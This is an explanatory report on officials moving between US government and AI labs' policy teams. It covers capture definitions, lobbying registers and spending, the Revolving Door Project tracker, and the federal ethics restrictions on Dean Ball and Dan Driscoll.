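# Moves between government and AI company policy teams, and where those teams sit inside the companies

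## What the revolving door is and what a company policy unit does

The revolving door is the movement of people between government posts and the companies those posts affect. Americans have argued about it since the late nineteenth century, in industries such as defence, banking and medicine. In artificial intelligence, the argument centres on frontier labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable AI models. These labs employ many former officials in their policy units. A policy unit is any team that works out a company's positions on law and government or presents them to officials.

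In June 2026 Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, announced a move of this sort. From April to August 2025 he had worked in the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which advises the president. His *Biography* describes him as the "primary staff drafter" of America's AI Action Plan, the Trump administration's AI strategy. He then spent most of a year at think tanks, and on July 6, 2026 he became head of strategic futures at OpenAI. Former officials who join a lab often work in global affairs, the usual corporate name for the unit that manages relations with governments worldwide and often oversees public policy. Ball did not join that unit; he wrote in *That Untravell'd World*, a post in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, that his new team would report to OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon.

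People described the hire differently. The first news report, Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI*, presented it as a gain for a company that was already effective in Washington and now had "someone who knows government on their side". Ball wrote that he had to "go inside" a lab to make his ideas about AI governance concrete. Revolving Door Project's *Dean Ball*, a profile by a group critical of such moves, presented the job alongside OpenAI's spending on lobbyists. These accounts can all be true, but they leave open what Ball may do for OpenAI that involves his old office, where his post sits in the company, whether its holder decides anything or only advises, and whether any public decision will come out differently because he took it.

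That last question is hard to answer. The Revolving Door Project points out that Ball favours federal preemption (a national law that would override the states' own AI laws), which is also one of OpenAI's main lobbying priorities. But Ball and OpenAI had both opposed SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required large AI developers to carry out safety tests, before Ball worked in the White House. His job there cannot have caused that earlier agreement.

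### Which way people move

Ball went from government to a company, and most reporting on the revolving door is about moves in that direction. People also move from companies into government. Sriram Krishnan was a general partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with large investments in AI, before serving as a senior White House adviser on AI policy. The two directions raise different concerns. An official who leaves government may have gone easy on a future employer, or may take advantage of old friendships afterwards. Someone who joins government may favour a former employer, or may bring along its view of what is reasonable.

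*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) counts moves in both directions between government and industry as the revolving door, and includes officials' staff as well as officials. Staff matter in AI because a fairly junior adviser may write most of a national strategy. Indirect moves matter too. Ball went from the White House to a think tank before joining a company, so a record of only his last employer would leave out his government job.

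A related move can happen without a government post, when a member of a body that oversees a company's managers, such as its board of directors or a trust with power over the board, takes a job under those managers. As with a regulator who joins a regulated firm, the prospect of the job may have softened the person's oversight.

### Regulatory capture

Critics of the revolving door fear regulatory capture, in which public decisions come to serve the interests of the industry they should govern. Writers disagree about how broadly to define capture. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes a very wide definition from the economist Ernesto Dal Bó: the process by which special interests affect state intervention in any form. Read literally, this definition covers every successful lobbying campaign, including one that corrects a mistake in a bill.

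Wei and colleagues define capture more strictly. They count a policy outcome as capture only if it goes against the public interest and industry influence brought it about. They add that some industry participation is desirable, because regulators need companies' technical knowledge.

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) drew up 27 patterns of what they call corporate capture, including the revolving door. They looked for these patterns in 100 articles published around four events: the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act and the AI summits in the UK, South Korea and France. They found 249 instances, mostly of reported conduct, such as what a company says about red tape or its disputed reading of copyright law. The total describes how companies behave, but it does not show that 249 public decisions came out worse.

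The stricter definition is more useful for judging a single hire, because anyone who alleges capture must then show both a worse outcome and a path from the company to it. Its weakness is that people disagree about what "the public interest" is. Wei and colleagues asked experts in 17 interviews what AI regulation should achieve and collected 14 distinct goals, so two people can agree on every fact about a law and still disagree about whether it shows capture.

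None of these definitions requires a bribe. Wei and colleagues class the revolving door with campaign donations, as a way of shaping officials' incentives, and set bribery aside as less relevant to the United States. Capture can also happen without any incentive. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) wrote, a year before joining OpenAI, that the process "need not be a corrupt one". He says it often grows out of routine contact between regulators and companies, because regulators find it hard not to defer to companies that know far more about a technical subject. Wei and colleagues also describe cultural capture, in which officials are more willing to adopt a position when it comes from people in their social circle or people whose status they respect.

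Capture can also lead to stricter rules. In the economist George Stigler's classic 1971 theory, established companies want strict rules, such as licences, because these keep new competitors out. Most of the experts who spoke to Wei and colleagues worried instead that AI regulation would be too weak or never be adopted. So the policy a company would like from a former official depends on the company and has to be checked in each case.

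### The government offices that recur

Besides Ball's old office, two other US bodies come up repeatedly in these moves. One is the National Security Council, the president's forum for foreign and military policy. Its White House staff coordinates federal departments on matters such as cyberattacks.

The other is the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI models, which was until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose official page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, gives its present name and describes it as industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing. In May 2026 NIST announced agreements for the centre to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, before their release. Anyone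 who has worked there knows first-hand how the government examines the labs' products.

### The jobs that "policy" covers

A title with "policy" in it can stand for at least six kinds of work, and one person may do several of them.

Lobbying is direct contact with legislators, regulators or their staff to win or stop a particular decision. Companies lobby through their own employees and through outside firms. The Revolving Door Project puts OpenAI's federal lobbying on AI and related issues, such as copyright and privacy, at $2.22 million for the first half of 2026. It puts the company's payments to four lobbying firms in the same period at $660,000. These figures exist because US law requires lobbyists to register and report. Lobbyists who used to be "covered officials", meaning they held sufficiently senior executive or legislative posts, must also disclose that they held those posts.

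Policy staff draft the company's positions, which means working out what the company wants before anyone lobbies for it. They read a bill, ask engineers and lawyers what it would do, and write the amendment or letter that others will take to officials. For example, by August 2026 OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the Commerce testing centre more money and support. A lobbyist can deliver that request, but the company decided to make it earlier, and that decision left much less of a public record.

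Policy research has a longer horizon. In a typical paper from 2025, Ball proposed that private bodies, supervised by government, certify labs that volunteer for scrutiny, and that those labs in return receive protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. He wrote the paper at think tanks, but labs produce similar ones. In 10 of the 17 interviews by Wei and colleagues, experts raised the concern that companies also steer outside research by directing academics' agendas or promoting particular researchers.

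Political communication uses speeches, op-eds and advertising to reach the press and the public, and officials through them. It can be hard to tell company messaging from personal views, because policy executives also speak for themselves. In October 2026, Dean Ball urged a lecture audience to resist the AI industry's assumption that machines will inevitably replace humans as the force behind society, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). It would be odd to call that company messaging, even though Ball was an OpenAI executive.

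Selling to government means persuading agencies to buy the company's models. The company is again dealing with officials, this time as customers. The AI Action Plan calls for faster adoption of AI across the federal government, and if agencies follow it, every lab that sells to them will have a bigger market.

Finally, a policy unit may work on the company's internal rules for releasing models, which set the tests a model must pass, what result counts as a failure, and who can delay a launch. A company can make these rules without legislators. Ball calls this internal governance, and he expects labs to shape, if not fully make, some of the most important decisions about frontier AI. His team is responsible for both internal governance and proposals for legislation.

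Each of these jobs raises a different concern when a former official takes it. A former official who becomes a lobbyist may contact former colleagues. Cooling-off periods address this by barring former officials from certain work, usually contacting their old office, for a fixed time after they leave. A former official who drafts the company's positions can tell its lobbyists whom to approach and which argument will work. This is behind-the-scenes work, which means advising an employer on how to deal with government without contacting officials oneself, and a ban on contact does not cover it. In a sales job, the concern is whether the official was involved in contracts before leaving. In work on release rules, old friendships matter little, and the concern is whether someone who knows what government testers look for will use that knowledge to make the models safer or to make them look good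 in the tests.

Readers learn very little from "former White House adviser joins AI company's policy team" unless they know which of these jobs the adviser took.

### Reporting lines and decision rights

A reporting line is the formal link between an employee and the manager who directs and assesses them. The manager sets the employee's priorities, decides what information to pass on and who attends which meetings, and has the largest say over pay and promotion. If a policy researcher reports to the head of lobbying, bills now before Congress will tend to crowd out slower work. If the researcher writes a paper that opponents quote at a hearing, the head of lobbying will have the most reason to be annoyed, and will also write the researcher's annual review. Under a head of safety research, the same person would face different pressure, perhaps to leave politics alone.

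The Commerce testing centre shows how much people read into such a link. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story on ABC News, cites two former officials who said that the centre's staff were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that the centre might alter or mute its findings in deference to the industry. Others thought that closeness to the president could bring prominence and perhaps money to the centre, which has a budget of only $10 million a year. The centre still formally belongs to the Commerce Department, so an organisation chart would not show the arrangement. Companies also have informal reporting lines.

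A reporting line is also different from a decision right, which is the recognised authority to approve, block or change a company decision rather than advise on it. An employee can report to the chief executive and have no decision rights, while someone three levels down can stop a launch by refusing to sign a test report. Ball wrote that his team's task is "shaping frontier AI policy", which could describe a team that has decision rights or one that only advises.

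### What the company may be buying

A lab that hires a former official may be paying for contacts, knowledge or goodwill, and often for a mixture. Contacts are the people in government who will take the new employee's call. Knowledge means understanding the subject and how an office works, including whose approval counts and which arguments have already failed there. Goodwill comes from officials still in office, who see a colleague leave for a well-paid job and may treat the company more kindly in the hope of a later offer, regardless of what the colleague does there.

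## Finding out who has moved, and counting them

The US government publishes no list of officials who leave for AI companies, so a reader has to combine several records to learn who moved, from which office and into which job. Checking them in this order saves time: the company's announcement, the person's official biography, the federal lobbying register, and the trackers that campaign groups compile.

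### Announcements and biographies

The first source to check is the company's announcement, because it gives the person's role. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic brings on policy heavyweight from Trump’s first term* (2026) reports that Chris Liddell, a deputy chief of staff in the first Trump White House, joined Anthropic's board of directors in February 2026. Lisa Gordon-Hagerty, who ran the National Nuclear Security Administration in the same administration, sits on a council that advises Anthropic on national security and the public sector. Anthropic's announcement of the council listed her government posts and her current job as chief executive of Wolverine Global. Neither appointment is a job in a policy unit, since Liddell helps oversee the company's managers and Gordon-Hagerty advises from outside, though a headline could describe either of them as a Trump official who went to Anthropic.

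Companies mostly announce prominent people, so this first step will miss most junior staff.

The biography gives the offices, titles and dates, and is usually more exact than the press. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI hires Trump's AI architect and Google's Shazeer*, called Dean Ball the architect of the AI Action Plan, while Ball's own biography describes him only as its main staff drafter. The dates need the most care because cooling-off periods usually run from the day an official leaves. They also reveal indirect moves such as Ball's. People or their employers write these biographies, so the government post is worth confirming in a government record, such as an archived agency page.

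### Reading a lobbying registration

The lobbying register is the only one of these sources that the law requires. The Secretary of the Senate and Clerk of the House, who run the register, set the thresholds in their guidance. Since January 2025, a company with its own lobbyists has had to register if it spends more than $16,000 a quarter on lobbying, and a lobbying firm if its income passes $3,500. The firm files separately for each client.

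Fierce Government Relations' *Lobbying Registration* for Anthropic took effect on November 1, 2025. Line 3 of the form lists the firm and line 7 lists the client. Line 12 describes the issues the firm expects to lobby on, including the AI Action Plan, export controls, energy permitting and AI safety.

On line 10, the line relevant to the revolving door, the firm names each lobbyist. If a lobbyist was a covered official "within twenty years of first acting as a lobbyist for the client", the firm must also state the posts that person held.

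Fierce named six lobbyists and gave past posts for all of them. Jake Vreeburg had been deputy executive secretary of the National Security Council and policy director of the House Republican Conference. Patrick Clifton, who is named on a supplementary page, had been a special assistant to President Trump from 2017 to 2019. Anthropic was paying for both men's services, but neither needed to be on its payroll, so a count of the company's hires would leave them out.

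Only Clifton's entry has dates. Kate Hull's includes work for Senator Bill Cohen, who left the Senate in 1997, so the firm disclosed more than the twenty-year rule requires. The entries for Kirk Blalock and Kirsten Chadwick are identical. Both list an assistant's post at the Department of Education, then special assistant to the president and deputy director of public liaison. They may have held the same jobs at different times, or someone may have pasted one entry into both rows, so both entries need checking against another source.

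A blank entry is also ambiguous. Kountoupes Denham Carr & Reid's *Lobbying Registration* for Anthropic, effective in December 2025, names four lobbyists. Two list long careers with members of Congress, and two list nothing. The latter two may never have held a covered post, or may have held one more than twenty years ago.

Companies report on their own lobbyists every quarter. In its filing for January to March 2026, Anthropic (2026) named seven and marked three of them as new. Those three had covered posts beside their names:

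- Anthony Cimino worked for the House Financial Services Committee until 2012.
- Benjamin Merkel was a special assistant to President Biden, dealing with the Senate, until January 2025.
- Justin Maturo was deputy chief of staff to a member of the House until January 2026, so he moved to Anthropic within about two months.

Anthropic's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for April to June names the same seven people but leaves the column for covered posts empty for all of them. The company gave these details only when it first listed each new lobbyist. The blanks in the first-quarter report therefore may not mean that the other four lobbyists had never been covered officials. They had joined the list earlier, so only their first filings would show whether they had held covered posts.

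The biggest gap is people who never lobby. Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, an employee counts as a lobbyist only after making more than one lobbying contact, and only if lobbying takes up at least a fifth of their work for the client over three months. Someone who works only behind the scenes does not have to be listed.

Anthropic illustrates this gap. Revolving Door Project's *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (2026) names four former officials at the company, three of them from the staff of the National Security Council. None of the four is among the seven lobbyists listed in Anthropic's reports for the first half of 2026, so a journalist who searched only the register would have missed them all. The law does not require people who only advise to register, so their absence is not a sign of a breach.

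### The Revolving Door Project's tracker

Trackers try to fill this gap by searching for people company by company. The largest for AI, Revolving Door Project's *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (2026), listed 98 names on August 3, 2026. The group's newsletter gave a total of over 100 on August 12.

To build the list, the Project's researchers ran targeted searches for people who had worked in the executive branch under President Biden and now worked for an AI company or sat on its board. They judged seniority from titles and the scope of each person's work, and checked careers against professional biographies and government records. They included companies whose business depends heavily on AI, but not those that merely use AI products.

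The newsletter gives counts for four companies. OpenAI had hired 22 of these officials, Anthropic 14, Meta 9 and Palantir 3. The newsletter names only two of the three hired by Palantir, a data-analysis company with large defence and immigration contracts. That makes 48 people across the four companies, so more than half of those on the list work somewhere else.

Many of those other employers are very different from a frontier lab, because the Project also counts chip makers, defence contractors, lobbying groups, venture capital firms with prominent AI investments, and consultancies with clients in the AI industry. A broad definition is reasonable for studying how widely the industry's money spreads. But a reader told that "98 officials went to AI companies" may wrongly picture 98 people at OpenAI and its rivals.

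Both the jobs and the employers vary. At Meta, one of the nine is a director of public policy and another manages a child safety project. One of Palantir's is a deployment strategist. At Anthropic, one of the 14 leads work with civilian federal agencies, which is closer to sales than to drafting legislation. OpenAI's total of 22 is therefore not a count of its policy staff, let alone its lobbyists.

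The Project covers only senior officials from the Biden administration because, it says, they are the people most likely to hold power under a future Democratic president. Ball, OpenAI's best-known policy hire of the summer, is not among the 22 because he worked for Trump. Liddell also served under Trump, so he would not count towards Anthropic's 14. The tracker also leaves out staff who worked only in Congress. While Trump is in office, one of his former advisers may be more useful than several of Biden's to a lab that wants a friendly hearing at the White House, but the tracker does not count how many former Trump advisers the labs have hired.

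It is also a poor guide to recruitment from the intelligence agencies. In *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, Constantin (2026) reported in November that OpenAI and Anthropic were hiring people with that background to protect themselves against foreign spies. Many intelligence officers are career staff with little public record, so searches of titles and biographies will tend to miss them. Those they find may work on security rather than policy.

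The tracker also lacks a comparison group. The Project does not say how many senior Biden officials there were in all, or how many went to banks, law firms or universities. A change of administration puts many experienced people on the job market at once, and the Project accepts that the Trump administration's cuts may also have pushed out some senior civil servants who had planned to stay. The total shows that many officials joined the industry, but without figures for the whole group and for other employers, it does not show that AI companies attracted an unusual share of them.

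Finally, the Project campaigns against such hiring and wants a future Democratic administration to keep these people out of senior posts. That gives it a reason to define the industry broadly and count generously, but it doesn't make the individual entries wrong. The names are more useful than the total because the group lists people's jobs and invites corrections, so readers can check any entry that matters to them.

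### Hires per thousand employees

Going by the raw counts, OpenAI hired 57 percent more former Biden officials than Anthropic. But OpenAI is also a bigger company. The Information, a technology news outlet, put its workforce at roughly 4,500 in July 2026. In May, The Information put Anthropic's at around 3,000. Dividing the hires by the number of employees gives:

- OpenAI: 22 ÷ 4,500 = 4.9 per thousand employees
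- Anthropic: 14 ÷ 3,000 = 4.7 per thousand employees

The difference falls from 57 percent to about 5 percent, small enough that one more hire would take Anthropic to 5.0 and put it ahead.

The headcounts are rough, and Anthropic's was almost three months old when the Project published its tracker. Anthropic had grown quickly from about 300 employees in December 2023 and probably had more than 3,000 by August. If it had 3,500, its rate would be 4.0. These figures are therefore too rough to rank the two labs, though they suggest that much of OpenAI's lead comes from its size. The same calculation for Meta would give a far lower rate, because Meta employs many times more people than either lab and most of them do work unrelated to AI policy.

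That problem affects the labs as well. Most of their employees are engineers, researchers, salespeople and support staff, and hiring another thousand engineers would lower the rate without changing anything in the policy unit. The share of the policy unit that came from government would be a better measure of influence. If, for illustration, 15 of OpenAI's 22 worked on policy, they would make up 30 percent of a 50-person unit and could set its habits and assumptions, but they would be 5 percent of a 300-person unit.

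The Project publishes no such share, and The Information's headcounts are for whole companies. Calculating it would require a list of everyone in the unit and their previous jobs. The lobbying register comes close to such a list for one small group, the lobbyists. At least three of the seven in-house lobbyists Anthropic named in early 2026 (43 percent) had been covered officials, as had all six lobbyists at Fierce and at least two of the four at Kountoupes Denham Carr & Reid. These figures include jobs in Congress, which the Project leaves out, so they are not directly comparable with its counts. Still, a rate of about five per thousand employees is a poor guide to how common former officials are among lobbyists.

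### Lobbying money

The register also shows what companies spend on federal lobbying. Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) reports that both companies set records in the first quarter of 2026, and The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026) reports that both spent even more in the second. The half-year totals and the payments to outside firms in this table come from the Revolving Door Project.

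| Federal lobbying, 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter | about $1 million | $1.56 million |
| Second quarter | $1.2 million | $1.97 million |
| First half | $2.22 million | $3.53 million |
| Paid to outside firms, first half | $0.66 million | $1.54 million |

Anthropic spent more in those six months than in all of 2025, as Axios reported in *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). The company's reports for 2025, which Legilist copies from the register, total $3.13 million.

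Adding the last two rows of the table together would count the same money twice, because a company has to include what it pays to lobbying firms in its own total, and those firms report the same money as income. Akin Gump's *New Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2009), a law firm's summary of the official rules, lists those payments among the expenses a company reports, along with staff pay and office overhead. So Anthropic spent $3.53 million in the first half, not the $5.07 million the two rows add up to. About 44 percent of its spending went to outside firms, compared with about 30 percent at OpenAI.

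Some published figures may contain this mistake. The Washington Examiner's *AI giant's lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration* gave Anthropic's spending as $1.18 million in the third quarter of 2025 and $1.1 million in the fourth, but Anthropic's own reports show $1.01 million and $840,000. Adding some outside fees to the company's totals would make the article's figures higher, though the gap could have another explanation.

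The same doubt applies to the most recent total for the labs. In October 2026 the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, reviewed third-quarter filings by OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* put their combined spending at about $7.5 million, up 23 percent on the second quarter. That increase implies about $6.1 million for the second quarter, but the three companies' own totals for that quarter, as reported by The Next Web, come to only $4.42 million. POGO may have added outside fees to totals that already included them. Its growth rate is probably safer to use than its dollar figure, since POGO presumably counted both quarters the same way. The difference between $4.42 million and $7.5 million is not good evidence that spending jumped by 70 percent over the summer.

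Even after these increases, the labs spend much less on lobbying than the largest technology companies. Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026) reports that Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter. That is more than OpenAI and Anthropic together spent in the first half of the year. Issue One's *Lobbying disclosures reveal Big Tech spends more than $226,000 per day* (2026) counted 324 lobbyists working for Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI in the second quarter, or about three for every five members of Congress.

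Federal lobbying totals exclude election spending. OpenAI executives have helped found and fund Leading the Future, a super PAC (a group that can spend unlimited sums on campaigns), and in May 2026 Anthropic gave $250,000 to the Republican Attorneys General Association. The totals also exclude lobbying of state governments, although both labs care a great deal about state AI laws.

Lobbying spending is also a poor guide to how many former officials a company has hired. Anthropic spent 59 percent more than OpenAI on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026, but the Project found fewer former Biden officials at Anthropic. Meta outspent both labs and had hired even fewer.

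## Checking what a former official may do for the new employer

Departure dates and job titles help determine which US legal restrictions apply to a former official. The main statute is section 207 of title 18, a criminal law. It limits what former officials may say to the government on someone else's behalf, but it does not stop them from taking a job. The limits depend on what they worked on and how senior they were. The federal Office of Government Ethics writes the regulations that explain the statute.

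### Did the official handle a matter with named parties?

The strictest bar applies at every rank and is permanent, lasting as long as the matter it covers. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, former executive-branch employees may not contact any federal department, agency or court to influence it on a "particular matter" if they worked on that matter "personally and substantially", it involved specific parties at the time, and the government has a stake in it.

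Contracts, grants, investigations and lawsuits all count. In AI, one example is the Commerce testing centre's agreement to evaluate Microsoft's models. Someone who negotiated it for the government could take a job at Microsoft the next week, but could never speak for Microsoft to federal officials about that agreement.

A two-year bar covers former officials who did not work on a matter themselves if it was pending under their official responsibility during their last year in government. The head of the office whose staff negotiated the Microsoft agreement would fall under this bar even if they had never read a draft.

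The two bars usually do not cover general policy, because it has no specific parties. The ethics office's regulations exclude legislation, rules of general application and the formulation of broad policy. The AI Action Plan addresses a whole industry, so neither bar stops someone who drafted it from later discussing it with officials on a company's behalf. The same is true of a bill on AI safety. But a contract that an agency signs to carry out the plan has a named party, so the permanent bar applies to anyone who worked on that contract.

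These bars are meant to stop people from changing sides in a deal or dispute, and a national strategy has no opposing side to join. The result is strange for anyone worried about regulatory capture. Someone who drafts a strategy that affects every frontier lab faces no lasting restriction for that work, even though a junior employee who handled one small purchase can never represent the seller on it.

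### How senior was the official?

Former "senior" officials have a one-year cooling-off period, which does cover general policy. During that year, they may not contact the department or agency they served in during their last year of service to seek official action on any matter.

The U.S. Code defines "senior" mainly by pay. The category includes everyone on the Executive Schedule, the pay scale for top appointees, and anyone whose basic pay is at least 86.5 percent of the schedule's Level II rate. In 2025 that rate was $225,700, so the threshold was about $195,200. Generals, admirals and some White House appointees also count.

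For two years after leaving office, "very senior" officials may not contact their old department or anyone in an Executive Schedule post elsewhere in the executive branch. These officials include the vice president, cabinet secretaries, the president's top aides, and people in the Executive Office of the President paid at level II.

None of these bans covers contact with Congress. A former White House adviser can lobby a senator the day after leaving, which matters a lot for labs whose main policy goal is a federal law.

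Separate rules apply to people who leave Congress. Former senators may not lobby either chamber for two years, and former House members may not for one. For staff, the ban depends on their pay and where they worked. Justin Maturo, who went from a House member's office to Anthropic's lobbying team within about two months, falls under a one-year ban if he earned at least 75 percent of a member's salary, or about $130,500. Even then, the ban covers only his former boss and that member's staff, so he could lobby other House offices from his first day. An equally well-paid Senate aide could not lobby anyone in the Senate for a year.

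### Why behind-the-scenes work is mostly legal

The bans apply to communications and appearances, so the ethics office's regulations allow a former official to coach the new employer's lobbyists, as long as the former official does not contact the government.

If a former official asks a colleague to pass on a message and wants the government to know who sent it, the message counts as the former official's own. Sitting silently in a meeting can also count as an appearance if the former official is there to influence the officials present.

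Section 207 restricts advice itself in two situations, each for one year. Former officials who took part in certain trade or treaty negotiations may not use restricted information to advise anyone on them. Former senior officials may not help a foreign government or foreign political party influence a US agency's decision.

### Rules that apply before the official leaves

A former official who has followed every rule since leaving may still have broken the law while in government. Section 208 of the same title forbids officials to work on a particular matter that affects the finances of a company with which they are negotiating a job. It is broader than the first two bars in section 207 because the matter need not have named parties. A rule aimed at the few companies that train the largest models could count as a particular matter, but a strategy for the whole economy probably would not.

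The ethics office's regulations apply earlier than section 208. An official who sends a company a CV, or responds to its approach without refusing, generally has to stay out of matters affecting that company. Under the STOCK Act of 2012, officials who file public financial disclosures must also report job negotiations to their ethics office within three business days. Agencies do not routinely publish these notices, so a journalist usually has to ask when the talks began and when the official stopped working on matters affecting the company.

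Procurement law adds a rare ban on taking the job at all. Officials who held certain roles, such as contracting officer or programme manager, on a contract worth more than $10 million may not accept pay from the contractor for a year. Officials involved in a smaller purchase must still report when a bidder approaches them about a job.

The Defense Department has two further rules. Section 847 of the defence authorisation act for 2008 covers senior officials who took part in purchases above $10 million. If they expect pay from a defence contractor within two years of leaving, they must request a written ethics opinion. The contractor may not knowingly pay them until they have received the opinion or 30 days have passed since they requested it. The other rule, section 1045 of the act for 2018, restricts lobbying and is important in Driscoll's case.

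Presidents sometimes also require their appointees to sign an ethics pledge. President Biden's pledge extended the one-year cooling-off period to two years. It also placed a one-year restriction on senior appointees helping behind the scenes with contacts they could not make themselves. President Trump revoked the pledge on January 20, 2025 without replacing it. No pledge appears to be in force now, and neither Ball nor Driscoll had to sign one on taking office.

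### Dean Ball

Ball's best-known government work, the AI Action Plan, is general policy, so it triggers neither the permanent bar nor the two-year one.

Whether he had a cooling-off period depends on his pay, which is not public and cannot be determined from his title, senior policy adviser. An employee on the General Schedule, the ordinary federal pay scale, would fall below the pay threshold for a cooling-off period, but White House offices also hire on other scales. He was almost certainly not "very senior", because in the White House science office only the director is paid at that level.

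If Ball was senior, the ban would have covered the whole Executive Office of the President, including the National Security Council staff, because Congress does not allow the ethics office to treat parts of the Executive Office as separate agencies. The ban would have ended in August 2026, a year after he left. It would have applied for roughly his first four to eight weeks at OpenAI, depending on the day it ended.

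On his first day at OpenAI, Ball could draft the company's proposals, advise its lobbyists, speak to members of Congress and call the Commerce testing centre about general AI policy. He could also call his old office if his government pay had been below the threshold, and by September 2026 he could do so regardless of pay.

He still may not represent OpenAI in any matter with named parties that he personally worked on in government. Until August 2027, he also may not represent it in any such matter that was under his official responsibility, though an adviser without authority over other people's decisions may have had few of these. It is not publicly known whether he handled any company's contract, grant or agreement.

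The Next Web's *Ahead of its IPO, OpenAI hires Trump’s AI-policy architect* (2026) reports that Ball will also keep a role at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. The bars cover contact on behalf of "any other person", including a think tank, so he could not avoid them by contacting an official as a fellow there. They already applied during his months between government and OpenAI.

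### Dan Driscoll

Dan Driscoll's case involves more rules. He was Secretary of the Army, the service's civilian head, for 18 months. According to ABC News' *Driscoll offers no reason for his exit as Army secretary* (2026), his last full day was September 2, 2026. Exactly two months later, OpenAI announced his appointment as senior counselor for national security modernization.

The Army secretary is on level II of the Executive Schedule, which puts Driscoll in the "senior" category, below "very senior." Under U.S. Army ethics guidance, the Secretary of Defense is the only Defense Department official subject to the broader two-year ban. Driscoll's cooling-off period under criminal law therefore lasts one year, until September 2027, and covers the whole Defense Department. A retired Army general's cooling-off period may cover only the Army, but the ethics office's regulations do not allow that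 narrower restriction for officials on the Executive Schedule.

Section 1045 then keeps part of the ban in place for a second year. The Department of Defense's instruction on the law, *Prohibition of Lobbying Activity by Former DoD Senior Officials* (2020), applies the two-year restriction to every Senate-confirmed appointee. Until September 2028, Driscoll may not lobby the department's political appointees, generals or admirals for OpenAI. The instruction does not include career senior executives among the officials he must avoid, so he could approach them after the first year.

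Section 1045 also bans some behind-the-scenes work, but only work that supports contacts with officials outside the Defense Department, and only on matters in which the department is an identifiable party. Driscoll may not help an OpenAI colleague prepare to lobby the White House over a Pentagon contract, but he may help the colleague prepare to lobby the Pentagon itself.

Submitting a bid in response to a public notice also does not count as lobbying under section 1045, and neither do communications that an existing contract requires. Either may still break section 207, especially in the first year. According to the instruction, section 1045 has no penalty or enforcement process of its own, whereas a wilful breach of section 207 can bring up to five years in prison.

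Driscoll's past dealings with OpenAI, if he had any, matter more than these dates. *OpenAI hires former US Army Secretary Dan Driscoll for security role* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI agreed in February 2026 to deploy its models on the Defense Department's classified network. Driscoll was then running the Army. If he personally worked on that agreement, he may never represent OpenAI to the government about it. If the agreement only fell under his responsibility, the bar lasts until September 2028. Possibly neither restriction applies, since the agreement was with the department and he ran one part of it. Any Army purchase of OpenAI's models during his tenure would be more likely to restrict him.

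Rogelberg (2026), in *OpenAI’s hiring of former Army Secretary just 2 months after Pentagon resignation*, cites Gwanhoo Lee, a professor at American University, who thinks Driscoll's move to OpenAI could raise conflict-of-interest concerns. In office, Driscoll pushed the Pentagon to buy commercial software instead of having its own built. OpenAI sells such software and may gain from the change. But the first two bars do not apply to a general preference for commercial products, because it names no company. Section 208 could matter only if he was already discussing a job with OpenAI while working on something that affected the company closely enough.

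The new job focuses on US allies, so the rule on foreign governments applies. Driscoll may advise an allied defence ministry on how to use AI, but until September 2027 he may not help it persuade a US agency to take a decision such as approving an export. He also took part in talks to end the war between Russia and Ukraine. If those talks were formally aimed at a treaty that needed the Senate's consent, then for a year he may not use restricted information from them to advise anyone on the negotiations. That restriction would not stop him from helping OpenAI offer cyber defence tools to Ukraine.

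Checking Driscoll's restrictions also requires the date he left his post as acting director of the ATF, the federal agency that regulates firearms and explosives. If he still held that post in September 2025 or later, his one-year ban extends beyond the Defense Department.

On his first day at OpenAI, Driscoll could advise its executives, meet allied governments, explain to colleagues how the Pentagon buys software, and lobby Congress, including on the defence budget, but he could not ask the Pentagon to buy OpenAI's software. The table lists the dates for both men.

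| | Ball | Driscoll |
|---|---|---|
| Left government | August 2025 | September 2, 2026 |
| OpenAI job | Started July 6, 2026 | Announced November 2, 2026 |
| Matters with named parties that he worked on | Permanent bar | Permanent bar |
| Such matters under his responsibility | Barred until August 2027 | Barred until September 2028 |
| Contact with old department | Barred until August 2026, if his pay was high enough | Barred until September 2027 |
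| Section 1045 | Does not apply | Applies until September 2028 |
| Lobbying Congress | Allowed | Allowed |

The most useful missing document is a written ethics opinion, which should list the matters Driscoll must avoid. If he took part in a purchase above $10 million, section 847 probably required him to request one before OpenAI paid him. The Defense Department keeps these opinions but does not routinely publish them, so a reporter would have to ask Driscoll, OpenAI or the Army for a copy.

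Section 1045 may also change. Responsible Statecraft's *DoD wants to water down curbs to let ex-officials lobby more* describes a Pentagon proposal for the 2027 defence authorisation act. The proposal would limit the two-year ban to the service or office where the person worked and end the ban on behind-the-scenes help. Congress rejected a similar request in 2020. Anyone checking Driscoll's position should read the final act to see whether the rules changed and whether any change applies to people who have already left.

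### The United Kingdom: Rishi Sunak and George Osborne

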